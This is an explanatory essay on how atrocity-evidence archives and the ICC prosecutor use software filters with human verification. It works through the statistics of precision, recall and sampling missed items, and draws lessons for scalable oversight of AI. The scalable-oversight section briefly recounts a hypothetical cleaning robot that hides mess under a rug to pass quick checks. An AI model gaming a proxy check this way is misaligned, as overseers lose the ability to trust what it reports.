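# Human verification of machine-filtered atrocity evidence and its lessons for overseeing AI

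## Atrocity archives, their filters and the problem of overseeing AI

An atrocity archive is a collection of videos, photographs, documents, social media posts and testimony that may help prove war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. Civil-society groups, United Nations bodies and prosecutors keep these archives, and the largest now hold tens of millions of items. No staff could examine that much, so software searches and sorts the material, people check what it selects, and a court may eventually see a small part of what they checked.

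Developers of advanced AI face a similar shortage, because their systems produce more code, text and decisions than anyone can read. *Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI systems when people cannot check all of the output, or cannot judge it unaided. The archives have worked under a comparable limit for more than a decade, on material where a mistake can cause a victim's case to fail or help convict the wrong person. Their experience is some of the best evidence available on what happens when people verify only what a machine has selected.

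### Who collects the evidence, and how much of it people see

The Syrian Archive, the best-known civil-society collection, began with one person and a few spreadsheets. Hadi Al Khatib was working for a rights organisation in Gaziantep, Turkey, when he noticed that nobody was cataloguing or fully checking the videos coming out of the Syrian war, and that some were disappearing. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's 2018 article *Dig into the Open Source Database of Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria*, he went back to Berlin in 2014 and started saving everything that turned up. Jeff Deutch co-founded the project. McBrien's *The Archive as Activism* reports that the founders later saw that the same workflow would serve other conflicts, which led to Mnemonic, the organisation that now runs all the archives.

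Mnemonic, which incorporated in 2018, reports holding over 30 million digital records, the equivalent of more than 100 years of video, across archives for Syria, Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Iran, according to its current entry in a registry of aid organisations (Mnemonic, 2026). One person working 1,700 hours a year would need more than five hundred years to watch a century of footage once, without pausing to check anything. The Syrian archive alone had passed seven million visual records by 2025, according to *Saving history*, an article by the Australian broadcaster SBS. The Ukrainian archive, mostly material from the messaging service Telegram, held over 7.6 million records when its manager spoke on LawPod's *Nataliia Gladkova On The Ukrainian Archive*.

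There are fewer figures for how much of this material people have verified, and Mnemonic's registry entry gives none. GIJN reported that in 2018 the Syrian Archive held over 1.5 million items and had fact-checked around 4,400 of them, or about three in a thousand. Al Khatib then had seven colleagues and 20 to 30 student assistants at universities around the world. The figure is old, but the Syrian collection has more than quadrupled since, so the number of verified items would have had to grow as fast to keep the share the same. The team worked incident by incident (861 of the checked videos went into a database of 212 chemical weapons attacks), so most unverified items had presumably not been checked yet, rather than checked and rejected.

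A second Syrian collection allows a rough estimate of how quickly people can review such material. By 2019, the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC), which dates from 2012, had preserved around 1.8 million pieces of online data. Its analysts had labelled more than 180,000 videos, and that year they averaged 8,560 a month. At that rate the whole 1.8 million would take about seventeen years, if the other items took as long as videos. Hiring more analysts would help only slowly, because SJAC trains each one for two to three months before they work in the live database. Repeated exposure to graphic footage also harms the people who watch it. SJAC planned to review videos made by the Islamic State group more slowly for that reason, so material likely to show serious crimes may wait longest. People using Bayanat, the database software SJAC built, have since labelled over 300,000 videos.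 The collection has also grown, and SJAC's *An Archive of Assad Government Documents* describes a million papers from intelligence facilities, state archives and detention centres alongside the earlier 1.8 million items.

The United Nations has its own bodies that gather and analyse evidence and prepare it for courts, since they cannot try anyone themselves. The UN set one up for Syria in 2016, according to the International Bar Association's *Justice for Syria*. In September 2018, the Human Rights Council created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), whose mandate, according to the IIMM, covers crimes committed since 2011. By the middle of 2026, the IIMM had collected and processed more than 28 million items from over 1,600 sources. It had far fewer witness statements and screening notes, 756 in total, although it puts great weight on first-hand testimony.

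In one year IIMM (2025) shared more than 24,000 items on crimes against the Rohingya, Myanmar's persecuted Muslim minority, with the International Court of Justice, the International Criminal Court (ICC) and a prosecutor's office in Argentina. These items were under a tenth of one percent of its holdings. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the staff had examined, since they also review plenty of material they never share, but it gives a sense of how little reaches courts and prosecutors. The investigators' capacity can also shrink while their collections grow. *Myanmar escalating aerial attacks on civilians* reports that in August 2026 they complained that funding cuts were reducing their "resources and capacity" as the crimes intensified.

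Prosecutors mostly come to these collections with a narrow question, such as who gave the order or which unit was in the town that day. The ICC's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied on videos that had first appeared on Facebook, and French authorities drew on Mnemonic's archive for their warrant against Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president. A senior analyst at SJAC remarked that a prosecutor would find it almost impossible to locate the right clip among millions of unlabelled ones. In 2022, the Syrian Archive held about three million records and 40 years of footage. Deutch said that year, in The New Institute's interview *An Archive of Atrocities*, that the job would become much more manageable if software could cut what a researcher has to search from three million records to three thousand.

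### Too much to check, or too hard to judge

The phrase "scalable oversight" covers two difficulties that are easily confused. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treated it as a problem of limited time for evaluation. In their example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can do well on both by hiding the mess under the rug.

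Everyone in this story knows what a clean office looks like but has little time to check, so Amodei and colleagues write of a limited "oversight budget" and ways to stretch it. One way is to combine a few slow, careful evaluations with many readings from a quick proxy, while learning when the proxy can be trusted. An archive that runs an object detector over every video and sends a small selection to trained investigators uses much the same arrangement.

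Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, start from a different problem, that of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They borrow an illustration in which people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a good deal of outdated or debunked material. A layperson could study a single answer for a week and still be unable to tell whether it was sound, outdated or debunked.

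The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both volume and difficulty as practical challenges, because frequent human evaluation is expensive and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate. As a rough test, the problem is volume if a competent checker with unlimited time would get the answer right, and difficulty if extra time would not help. The two are not always easy to separate. Bowman and colleagues were studying difficulty, but one of their two tasks was mainly a volume problem, because participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes fifteen to thirty minutes to read.

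For most of the past decade, AI researchers worried less about the volume of AI output than about output too advanced for experts to understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) predicts that volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and the paper found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had risen while human review comments per line of code had fallen. Its evidence also suggests that the two problems are linked, because people who stop reading when there is too much may later be unable to judge what they do read. The paper cites randomised experiments in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help came away worse at reading and debugging code, and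 it quotes an Anthropic employee describing days when everything breaks and the reason is a mystery.

Bodkin and colleagues also write that they know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. That may be strictly true, but people have been scaling human checking to large volumes of other material for years, and atrocity archives are a demanding example. The challenge for these archives is the volume of material, far more than the difficulty of judging it. SJAC's analysts are all native Arabic speakers, most of them Syrians who know the local dialects and geography, and they understand the content of a video much better than any filter that ranked it. They cannot keep up with the volume, but they are not in the position Bowman and colleagues imagine, of a supervisor who knows less than the machine.

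### The path of an item

Suppose a resident of a shelled town posts a video on Telegram. An archive's crawler downloads it, with the accompanying text and upload date, before the platform or the uploader can delete it, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Software then determines whether people will examine the video and how soon, a step called triage. Items it passes on form the review pile; the rest, the discards, usually stay in storage unopened. A reviewer who takes the video from the pile has to verify it by establishing what it shows, where and when someone filmed it, and whether it is genuine. From the download onward, the archive keeps a chain of custody, the record of who held the file, what they did to it and when. If the video ends up in a criminal case, the prosecution must disclose relevant material to the defence, including anything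 that helps the accused. Judges then decide whether they may consider the video at all (its admissibility) and how much weight to give it. The video can drop out at any of these points. If the filter wrongly discards it, nothing distinguishes the file from the others in storage, whereas a judge who wrongly excludes it normally issues a ruling that somebody can challenge.

### Four measures of a filter

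Four numbers describe how well a filter works. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are relevant. *Precision* is the share of the review pile that is relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant items that reach the review pile. *Elusion* is the share of discarded items that are relevant.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000,000 items, of which 1% are relevant. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly passes on one in every twenty irrelevant items. The figures are invented, but the prevalence is not outlandish. SJAC had marked 2,686 videos as high priority by the time its analysts had labelled 180,000, which comes to about 1.5%. (That is no estimate for the whole collection: the analysts were working through it in date order, and "high priority" is a stricter test than "relevant".)

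| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review pile | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15.4% (precision) |
| Discards | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 | 0.11% (elusion) |
| All items | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% (prevalence) |

Recall comes from the "Relevant" column: 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%.

The saving is large. At the pace of SJAC's analysts in 2019, a million items would take almost ten years and the review pile would take under seven months. Yet about 85% of what the reviewers open is irrelevant, even though the filter errs on only 5% of irrelevant items. Those items outnumber the relevant ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of them is still more than five times as many as the 9,000 the reviewers want. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is

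precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and prevalence dominates it. If 10% of the archive were relevant, the same filter would have a precision of 67%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would fall to 1.8%, and reviewers would open more than fifty items for each one worth having. A precision figure from one collection therefore does not carry over to another, even if the software is identical.

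Elusion misleads in the opposite direction, because it nearly always looks small. In the table, only about one discard in 940 is relevant, yet the discards contain a tenth of all the evidence. If recall fell to 50%, with 5,000 relevant items lost, elusion would rise only to 0.53%. Elusion should be compared with prevalence, since a filter that sorted items at random would have an elusion of 1% here. Recall is the measure a victim or a defendant would care about, and it is also the hardest of the four to know, because it depends on counting relevant items that nobody has looked at.

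The table gives recall for the filter alone, but reviewers also miss relevant items. If they recognised 80% of the 9,000 relevant items the filter passed to them, they would find 7,200. The share of relevant items that make it through the whole process, or *end-to-end* recall, would then be 72%.

All four numbers also depend on what counts as relevant. Deutch's reduction from three million records to three thousand makes sense for a researcher looking for one type of munition. But if any record that might help prove a crime counted as relevant, and 1% of the three million qualified, there would be 30,000 relevant records. With only three thousand kept, recall could not exceed 10%, however good the software was.

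None of the four accounts for evidence that never entered the archive. People film air strikes, illegal munitions and ruined hospitals, but in the interview with The New Institute, Deutch said that many human rights groups have very little documentation of sexual violence, little on torture apart from leaked material, and virtually nothing on forcible eviction. Even a filter with perfect recall would find very little evidence of those crimes in such a collection.

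## How software sorts the material and how often it is wrong

A filter that searches video for a single kind of object, such as a tank or a cluster bomb, is the simplest to follow from end to end. Forensic Architecture, a research group that investigates human rights violations with the tools of architects, built one with the company Element AI and released it as open-source software called Mtriage. *Objects of violence* (Kermode, Akturk and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works and how it performed in two investigations.

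### From single frames to a ranked list

An investigator gives Mtriage a few search terms and a range of dates, and it downloads the videos that YouTube returns. It cuts each video into still frames, one per second, and passes every frame to a *classifier*, a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures to estimate how likely a new picture is to contain the object the investigator is looking for. A ten-minute video therefore gets 600 scores. The software turns those scores into one number per video and sorts the videos by it. The results appear on a web page where each video is a grey bar, with red marks at the seconds that scored highly. The investigator can hide every mark below a chosen score and re-sort the videos by other measures.

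Relevant footage can be lost at every step, usually for mundane reasons. A YouTube search may miss a video whose title is in a language the search terms don't cover. If the software samples one frame per second, an object in view for half a second has only a 50% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Even if the object does appear, it may be blurred if the camera was moving.

The step from 600 scores to one number involves a real trade-off. Suppose the software ranks each video by its highest-scoring frame. That suits brief glimpses, but a long video gives the classifier more chances to go wrong. If it wrongly marks one irrelevant frame in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent of each other, a ten-minute video with nothing in it has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%, of containing at least one false mark. (Neighbouring frames look alike, so real mistakes come in clusters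 and the true figure would be lower.)

Forensic Architecture instead sorted one set of videos by the share of frames that the classifier had marked. This reduces the effect of stray mistakes but puts long recordings at a disadvantage. If the classifier checks one frame per second, a ten-minute video in which a tank appears for six seconds scores 1%, while a twenty-second clip with a single mistaken frame scores 5% and ranks above it.

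Someone also has to decide how far down the list to go. Kermode and colleagues leave this to the investigators, who start at the top and work down until they notice that the predictions are no longer accurate. This is a sensible use of their time, but the stopping point depends on the precision of the last few videos and doesn't take recall into account. A relevant video that looks unlike the training images may be two hundred places further down, after the kind of run of false alarms that leads people to stop.

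Even a perfect object detector would miss some evidence, because much useful footage doesn't show the object. *Computer Vision and Machine Learning for Human Rights Video Analysis* (Aronson, 2018) quotes Eyal Weizman of Forensic Architecture as saying that for every shot showing both a shooter and a victim, many more show only one of them, or what happened just before or after, or record only the sound. Investigators reconstruct events by fitting such fragments together. A clip of people running down a street may establish the minute a shell landed, but a munitions filter would rank it near the bottom.

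### Training pictures from 3D models

Classifiers usually need thousands of labelled pictures to learn from, which are easy to collect for cars or dogs, but nobody has that many clear photographs of a particular banned munition. The Syrian Archive faced this problem when it wanted to find cluster munitions in its videos. According to the research foundation Nesta, comparable tools were either in private hands, many of them for military use, or too generic. The archive worked with VFRAME, which develops computer vision for human rights work. Students and researchers at a human rights centre in Berkeley helped label munitions by hand, but this produced only hundreds of examples, which was not enough. The team then used 3D modelling software to generate photorealistic pictures of the munitions under many conditions.

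Forensic Architecture had a similar problem with the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas grenade made by the American company Safariland. Exports of military equipment from the United States are usually on the public record, but exports of tear gas are not, so monitors learn which countries have bought the grenade only when somebody photographs one there. Because such photographs are scarce, Kermode and colleagues built a digital model of the grenade from photographs taken at many angles. They wrote software to vary its label, dents, scratches and dirt, and to choose a new camera position, focal length and exposure for each picture. One game engine produced 700 detailed images. Another produced 20,000 cruder ones, with random photographs as backgrounds and cubes, spheres and cylinders in front of the grenade to hide parts of it. Rendering also removes the need to label the images by hand, because the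 software can mark the grenade's pixels as it draws them.

The classifier may learn to recognise computer graphics instead of grenades. To prevent this, the team added a small second network that predicted, from the classifier's internal signals, whether a picture was a photograph or a rendering, and trained the classifier to make those predictions fail. On a small set of real photographs, models that had also trained on rendered images learned faster and performed better. Adding the second network helped the plain classifier a good deal, but it helped less with a model that labels individual pixels, and not at all with one that outlines each object separately.

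These results give the "area under the ROC curve", which is the probability that a random picture with a grenade scores higher than a random picture without one. It is a fair measure of ranking, but it does not depend on how rare grenades are. The filter in the earlier million-item table would score about 0.93 whether 67% or 1.8% of its review pile was relevant.

Renderings also cover only the variations that somebody thought to render. VFRAME partly makes up for this by also training on real footage in which researchers have tagged munitions. This should steadily improve detection of the kinds of munition people are already finding, but it can't do much for a type that the filter keeps ranking too low for anyone to see.

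### Mtriage's two trials

In the Triple-Chaser investigation, a trained researcher spent a full working week searching online sources and found 173 images of the grenade. Mtriage scanned the same sources in a couple of hours.

The software was much faster, but the comparison is between a person's finished selection and a machine's first pass. Kermode and colleagues do not report how many of the 173 images the software ranked highly, whether it found any that the researcher had missed, or how long someone then spent discarding false alarms. They could have used the 173 images to measure the software's recall. If it had ranked 150 of them near the top, its recall would have been 87%, at least for the kind of image a person can find in a week.

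The other test concerned the 2014 battle of Ilovaisk in eastern Ukraine, where investigators were looking into allegations of a military presence. A researcher who was an expert on relations between Ukraine and Russia had found 37 relevant YouTube videos in three weeks of full-time work. The team then ran Mtriage with three or four search terms, a much narrower search than his. It returned about 600 videos, which one computer downloaded and scored in around four hours. The same researcher worked down the ranked list and, in less than 20 minutes, found two videos he had not seen before. Both proved important to the investigation.

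This result is the more persuasive one because it produced evidence that the investigators used. It also shows that at least 39 relevant videos were online, so the recall of the manual search, after three weeks of expert work, was at most 95%. The software's recall is unknown because nobody counted the relevant videos among all 600, including those too far down the list for the researcher to open. It would also help to know how many of the original 37 were among the 600 and where they ranked. The 20 minutes also followed three weeks of study, and a newcomer would not have known at a glance which videos were new or why they mattered.

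The Ilovaisk trial also did not test rendered images, because its tank classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. Kermode and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that two cases cannot replace a larger study, and that they would learn more from watching investigators use the tool than from the classifier's accuracy.

### Filters that write descriptions

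A filter like Mtriage detects only what its classifier was trained to recognise. If an investigator later wants ambulances instead of tanks, someone has to find or train another classifier and run the footage through it again. Multimodal models, which handle pictures, sound and text together, offer a way to avoid this. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for police body-camera footage in which one such model writes a structured description of every 30-second stretch of video and sound. The descriptions go into a database that reviewers can search by keyword. The system can run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small archive could afford.

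A keyword search of a model's descriptions can find only what the model wrote down, before anyone knew what the investigator would ask. If the description reads "three soldiers beside a truck", no later search will find the shoulder patch that would have identified their unit. Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026) found in *BodyCam-VQA* that current models for describing images frequently overlook such details in body-camera footage, including valuable evidence and the finer points of how officers and suspects interact, partly because of chaotic scenes, poor picture quality and noisy sound. They use another model to generate probing questions about the video, so that the answers fill gaps in the description, and they report that this gives a more detailed and reliable record. However, the model that generates the questions still has to guess what will matter in a case.

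### What the ICC prosecutor has automated

The Office of the Prosecutor at the International Criminal Court has gone further than most archives in adopting commercial tools. It launched Project Harmony in 2022 with help from Microsoft and the consultancies Accenture and Avanade. The office's 2023 annual report, *Delivering Better*, lists automatic transcription and translation and the detection of faces and objects among the project's functions. These run alongside a new evidence vault, a commercial platform for reviewing evidence, and OTPLink, a website through which anyone can send the office material. At the time of the report, the office was still developing a part of OTPLink that would give staff AI-written summaries of the submissions they had to review.

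The report predicts that work on audio and video that used to take four to six weeks may take hours or minutes, and that the project will reduce human bias. But it gives no error rate for any of the tools, so readers cannot tell whether the tools reduce bias or replace it with their own mistakes. One of the office's senior trial lawyers, quoted in the report, was enthusiastic about the new capabilities but called AI "no silver bullet".

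Too little public information exists about how the tools have performed since then to judge them in 2025 or 2026. In a report to its member states, the International Criminal Court (2025) said that OTPLink and "new technologies" were instrumental in the progress of its Libya investigation during 2024. The report did not specify the technologies, so an outsider cannot tell whether face detection, for instance, had led to any suspects. In the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's next annual report, *The law in action* (2024), one of its cyber investigators describes building tools to help colleagues collect web pages and media by hand, because automated collection had trouble with material that changes or disappears quickly.

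OTPLink does supply some hard numbers about the material itself. Between its launch on 24 May 2023 and 5 October that year, it took in 10,528 submissions containing 44,705 files. Staff sorted them as follows, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor:

| Category | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General communications | 9,687 | 92.0% |
| In need of further review | 693 | 6.6% |
| Evidence relevant to a situation | 99 | 0.9% |
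| Formal communications about alleged crimes | 48 | 0.5% |

A "situation" is the court's term for a conflict or country that it is examining. The four categories add up to one less than the total. So fewer than one submission in a hundred counted as relevant evidence, close to the invented 1% in the million-item example. The true share could be higher. It would have been 7.5% if every submission that needed further review had turned out to be relevant. The count also leaves out any evidence that the office's staff overlooked among the general communications.

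Between October 2023 and October 2024, the flow grew to about 200 submissions a day. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor received 74,803 submissions that year, containing 401,488 files, and classed 59,399 of the submissions (79%) as general correspondence. The remaining 15,404 exactly match the number of formal communications about alleged crimes that the office reports for the year, so it had apparently begun to file everything else as general correspondence. Of those formal communications, 12,611 concerned an existing investigation or prosecution. The 2024 counts don't list relevant evidence separately, and a communication about a case may contain nothing that would help prove it. The fall in general correspondence from 92% to 79% may therefore reflect a change in filing as much as any improvement in what people sent.

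### How rarity fills the review pile with false alarms

Suppose the office had run its 2023 submissions through the filter from the million-item example, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The filter would have sent staff 89 of the 99 relevant submissions and missed the other ten. It would also have sent them about 521 of the 10,429 irrelevant ones. Staff would have opened about 610 submissions instead of 10,528, and roughly one in seven of the 610 would have been relevant.

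That might be an acceptable bargain, but it gets worse quickly as relevant items become rarer. Here is the same filter on three archives of a million items each:

| Prevalence | Relevant items passed on | Irrelevant items passed on | Review pile | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 | 66.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15.4% | 0.91% |
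| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 | 1.8% | 0.09% |

When prevalence drops from 1% to 0.1%, the archive holds 90% fewer relevant items, but the review pile shrinks by only 13%. Nearly all of the remaining pile is false alarms, and their number depends on how many irrelevant items the archive holds, which has hardly changed. To make half of the pile relevant, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate more than fiftyfold without losing any recall. Raising the score an item needs to pass the filter reduces false alarms, but it normally lowers recall too.

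For many real questions, the relevant items are even rarer. A prosecutor who wants to know which unit was in a certain town on a certain day may need thirty items out of a million, and this filter would return 27 of them along with 50,000 others. To avoid this, investigators first narrow the search to a place and a few dates, which raises the share of relevant items in what remains. That works only if the dates and places in the archive are right, and for many items nobody has checked them.

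The false-alarm rate also limits how much work a filter can save. At a rate of 5%, people would still have to review at least about a twentieth of an archive in which most items are irrelevant. Jeff Deutch of the Syrian Archive hoped for software that could cut three million records to three thousand. That would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% or less, even if every record the filter kept were irrelevant.

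### Error rates on real footage

Few tests measure both recall and false alarms on rough, unstaged video. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) comes fairly close, testing a system that raises an alarm when a camera picks up fighting or vandalism. On its developers' validation clips, the system recognised the action correctly 94% of the time. In a test of the alarms, it caught 82% of the fights and 78% of the vandalism, and raised no false alarms on 50 normal clips.

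The paper concludes that an alert from the system is almost always correct. This is true of the mix of clips in the test but may not hold on a street where fights are rare, because 50 normal clips are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A system that wrongly flags 5% of normal clips would still flag none of 50 about 8% of the time. Statistically, the result rules out only rates above roughly 6%. At that rate, with 80% recall and 1% prevalence, only about 12% of alerts would be correct. To show that the rate was below the 0.09% in the last row of the table above, the testers would have needed more than 3,000 normal clips with no false alarms.

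Most of the actions the system missed were very short or filmed from a distance, and much of the footage from a war zone is like that. People film air strikes from distant rooftops, and they tend to drop the phone and run when something lands nearby.

Police body cameras offer a larger body of rough footage to test on. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) collects public recordings from American police departments, full of sudden camera movement and crowded scenes, and labels what happens in them second by second. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the collection contains 185 hours of video, in which 33 students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. When the researchers tested twelve AI models, the best correctly identified what was happening in one-minute clips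 about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. Even the best models had trouble recognising that an officer had drawn a weapon, which is probably the event a reviewer of this footage would least want to miss.

The 77% accuracy figure cannot be used directly in the precision formula, because accuracy combines missed events and false alarms. If an officer draws a weapon in 1% of clips, a model that always answers "no weapon" is 99% accurate but never detects one. The test does show that general-purpose models made basic mistakes on this kind of video at a rate no court would accept from a witness. Chung, one of the two lead authors, said that even 95% accuracy would not be enough for police departments to rely on. Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, still thinks AI could cut the time needed to review footage by a factor of a hundred or more, with people making the judgements. By the arithmetic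 above, that requires a false-alarm rate under 1%.

The Princeton results may not hold exactly for atrocity archives. The researchers did not test the specialised products that some police departments already use. Phone recordings from Aleppo also differ from American police body-camera footage, though they are unlikely to be any easier to interpret. The more serious limitation is the age of the models tested. They included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, both released in 2025, and later models are better at most tasks. According to Princeton Engineering, however, models that were improving rapidly at coding and transcription had not improved substantially at real body-camera video.

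The published figures from a 2026 INTERPOL operation do not show how often its face-matching software succeeded. In June 2026, 28 officers and experts from eleven countries met in Tunis for five days to search jihadist groups' online propaganda for suspects. INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) reports that they extracted 108,076 images of faces. AI tools removed duplicates and poor-quality pictures before the face search, which left 6,362. Dividing 126 by 108,076 gives about one identification per 860 faces, but most of those faces were never searched. Dividing by 6,362 would not give a reliable rate either, because Iraqi officers added hundreds of images from their own files, and thousands of images were still waiting for processing when INTERPOL announced the 126 identifications.

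Dividing 126 by 6,362 gives 2%, which isn't an error rate either, because most of the people in the pictures may not be in INTERPOL's database, and for them "no match" is the right answer. Measuring recall would require knowing how many of the faces belonged to people in the database. The clean-up also has its own recall. It removed 94% of the images, and a suspect who appeared only in blurred footage would have been removed before the face search began.

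INTERPOL says that trained officers reviewed the AI's output. This review is essential in face matching because the software makes so many comparisons that even a very low error rate can leave reviewers with many false matches to rule out. Suppose the database held 100,000 faces and the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons (both figures are invented). Searching for 6,362 faces would take about 636 million comparisons and produce about 636 false matches, about five times the 126 suspects identified. The announcement does not give the number of candidate matches that officers rejected, which would have been the most useful figure for judging the system.

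Mistakes in automatic transcripts are harder to notice, because an investigator who searches a transcript may never listen to the recording. Aronson warned in 2018 that software trained on newspapers and official documents might handle slang and regional dialects poorly, and that developers would need training material in those dialects. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but mostly for languages with plenty of transcribed recordings. The ICC is investigating crimes in Libya, Darfur and Myanmar, where witnesses and soldiers often speak varieties with far fewer such recordings. Even software with high overall accuracy could still get the words an investigator searches for wrong, because these tend to be the names of villages, commanders and armed groups, which are rare in ordinary speech and easy to mistake for more common words.

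Translation can garble names that transcription got right. If transcription preserved 90% of the mentions of a village and translation preserved 90% of those, a keyword search could find at most 81%. Reviewers would see no sign in the results that at least 19% were missing, because a misheard name usually comes out as a real word.

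## Estimating what the filter missed

Investigators notice a filter's false alarms within minutes of opening the review pile, but they can't see the relevant items it discarded. People who judge a filter by its review pile are therefore judging only its precision, the share of selected items that are relevant.

The best-known demonstration comes from a $237 million lawsuit over the construction of the San Francisco area's BART rail network (the case was identified later, in Blair's 1996 *STAIRS Redux*). Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search system called STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents that a company was using to defend itself in the suit. The company's two main lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers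 graded the documents that came back, asked for changes, and stopped only when they were willing to state in writing that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents, which they considered the minimum for a proper defence.

To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then took random samples from the parts of the remaining documents where they expected to find relevant ones. The lawyers graded the sampled documents without knowing where they came from. Across 40 of the requests, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. That figure is a maximum, because the researchers counted no misses in the parts of the collection they hadn't sampled.

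The lawyers' searches had an average precision of 79%, so most of the documents they read were relevant. In one search, every document returned was relevant, yet the search had found at most 2.8% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron wondered whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Searches that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt had slightly higher precision, at 85%, but the difference could have been due to chance.

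Most of the missed documents used different words from the search terms. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and some related names. People who were critical of what had happened used that word, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. This should worry a war crimes investigator, because the people who write the most incriminating papers have the strongest reasons to avoid the obvious words. In another search, the researchers found five different names for a single device. They stopped after more than 40 hours because they had run out of time, and they had no reason to think they had found every name.

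Modern software handles synonyms much better, so the 20% is a poor guide to what a search would find today. The lawyers' overconfidence is the more lasting result, because anyone who reads only what a search returns is in their position. That overconfidence also had practical consequences. According to Blair, IBM said its own studies had put the system's recall at 80–90%, and the other side settled partly because IBM had convinced them that it had better control of the documents.

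### Sampling the discards

To estimate what the filter missed, the lawyers would have needed to review some of the items it discarded. Reading the review pile more carefully would not have helped. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no procedure can put a useful limit on the number of misses if it uses only judgements about items the filter passed on. Imagine two archives with identical review piles, one with nothing relevant among its discards and the other with thousands of relevant items there. Reviewers would make the same judgements in both, so nobody could tell the archives apart from those judgements alone.

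Fortunately, they don't have to open very many. In the earlier million-item example, the review pile contained 9,000 relevant items and the filter discarded 941,500 items. Suppose the staff have found all 9,000, and they now open 3,000 discards chosen at random and find three relevant ones. That is an elusion of 0.1%, which suggests about 940 misses among all the discards. The estimated recall is then

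9,000 / (9,000 + 940) ≈ 90.5%

which is very close to the true figure of 90%.

The sample contained only three relevant items, and another could easily have contained one or six. The usual way to allow for this is an exact 95% interval. Its upper end is the elusion at which a sample of 3,000 would contain three or fewer relevant items only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the elusion at which it would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or about 190 to 2,750 missed items, so recall is between about 77% and 98%.

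Using an exact interval matters here because the approximation in most introductory textbooks works badly with such small counts. It would put the lower end of the interval below zero and the upper end at about 2,000 misses instead of 2,750.

Even if the 3,000 discards checked had contained nothing relevant, the filter could still have missed relevant material. By an approximation called the "rule of three", when *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here the limit would be 0.1%, or about 940 misses, so recall would probably be above about 90%.

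Checking 3,000 discards would take about eleven days at the speed of the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's analysts in 2019, compared with nearly seven months for the review pile. The check is well worth the time for an archive that has no other estimate of its filter's recall.

Greater certainty is much more expensive. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that anyone who wants to rule out *m* misses among *N* discards has to open a number of discards roughly proportional to *N*/*m*. Choosing each item in light of the previous ones doesn't get around this, and neither does labelling the entire review pile. For the 941,500 discards in the example, the numbers are as follows:

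| Misses to rule out, with 95% confidence | Discards to open, with no relevant items found | Time at SJAC's 2019 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 2,800 | 10 days |
| 100 or more | 27,800 | 3 months |
| 10 or more | 244,000 | 2 years 4 months |
| Any at all | 894,000 | 8 years 8 months |

To be 95% sure that the filter missed nothing, the staff would have to open 95% of what it discarded, so the filter would save them little work.

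### Rare items and decisive ones

A sample large enough for one question may be far too small for another. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same filter would forward 900 relevant items and miss 100. A sample of 3,000 discards would contain no relevant items about 73% of the time. In that case, the rule of three would again put the upper limit on misses at about 950, but the staff would have found only 900 relevant items, so they could conclude only that recall is probably above 49%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar warning about a result that sounds impressive. If 1% of items are relevant, an audit showing that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the collection guarantees a recall of only 50%.

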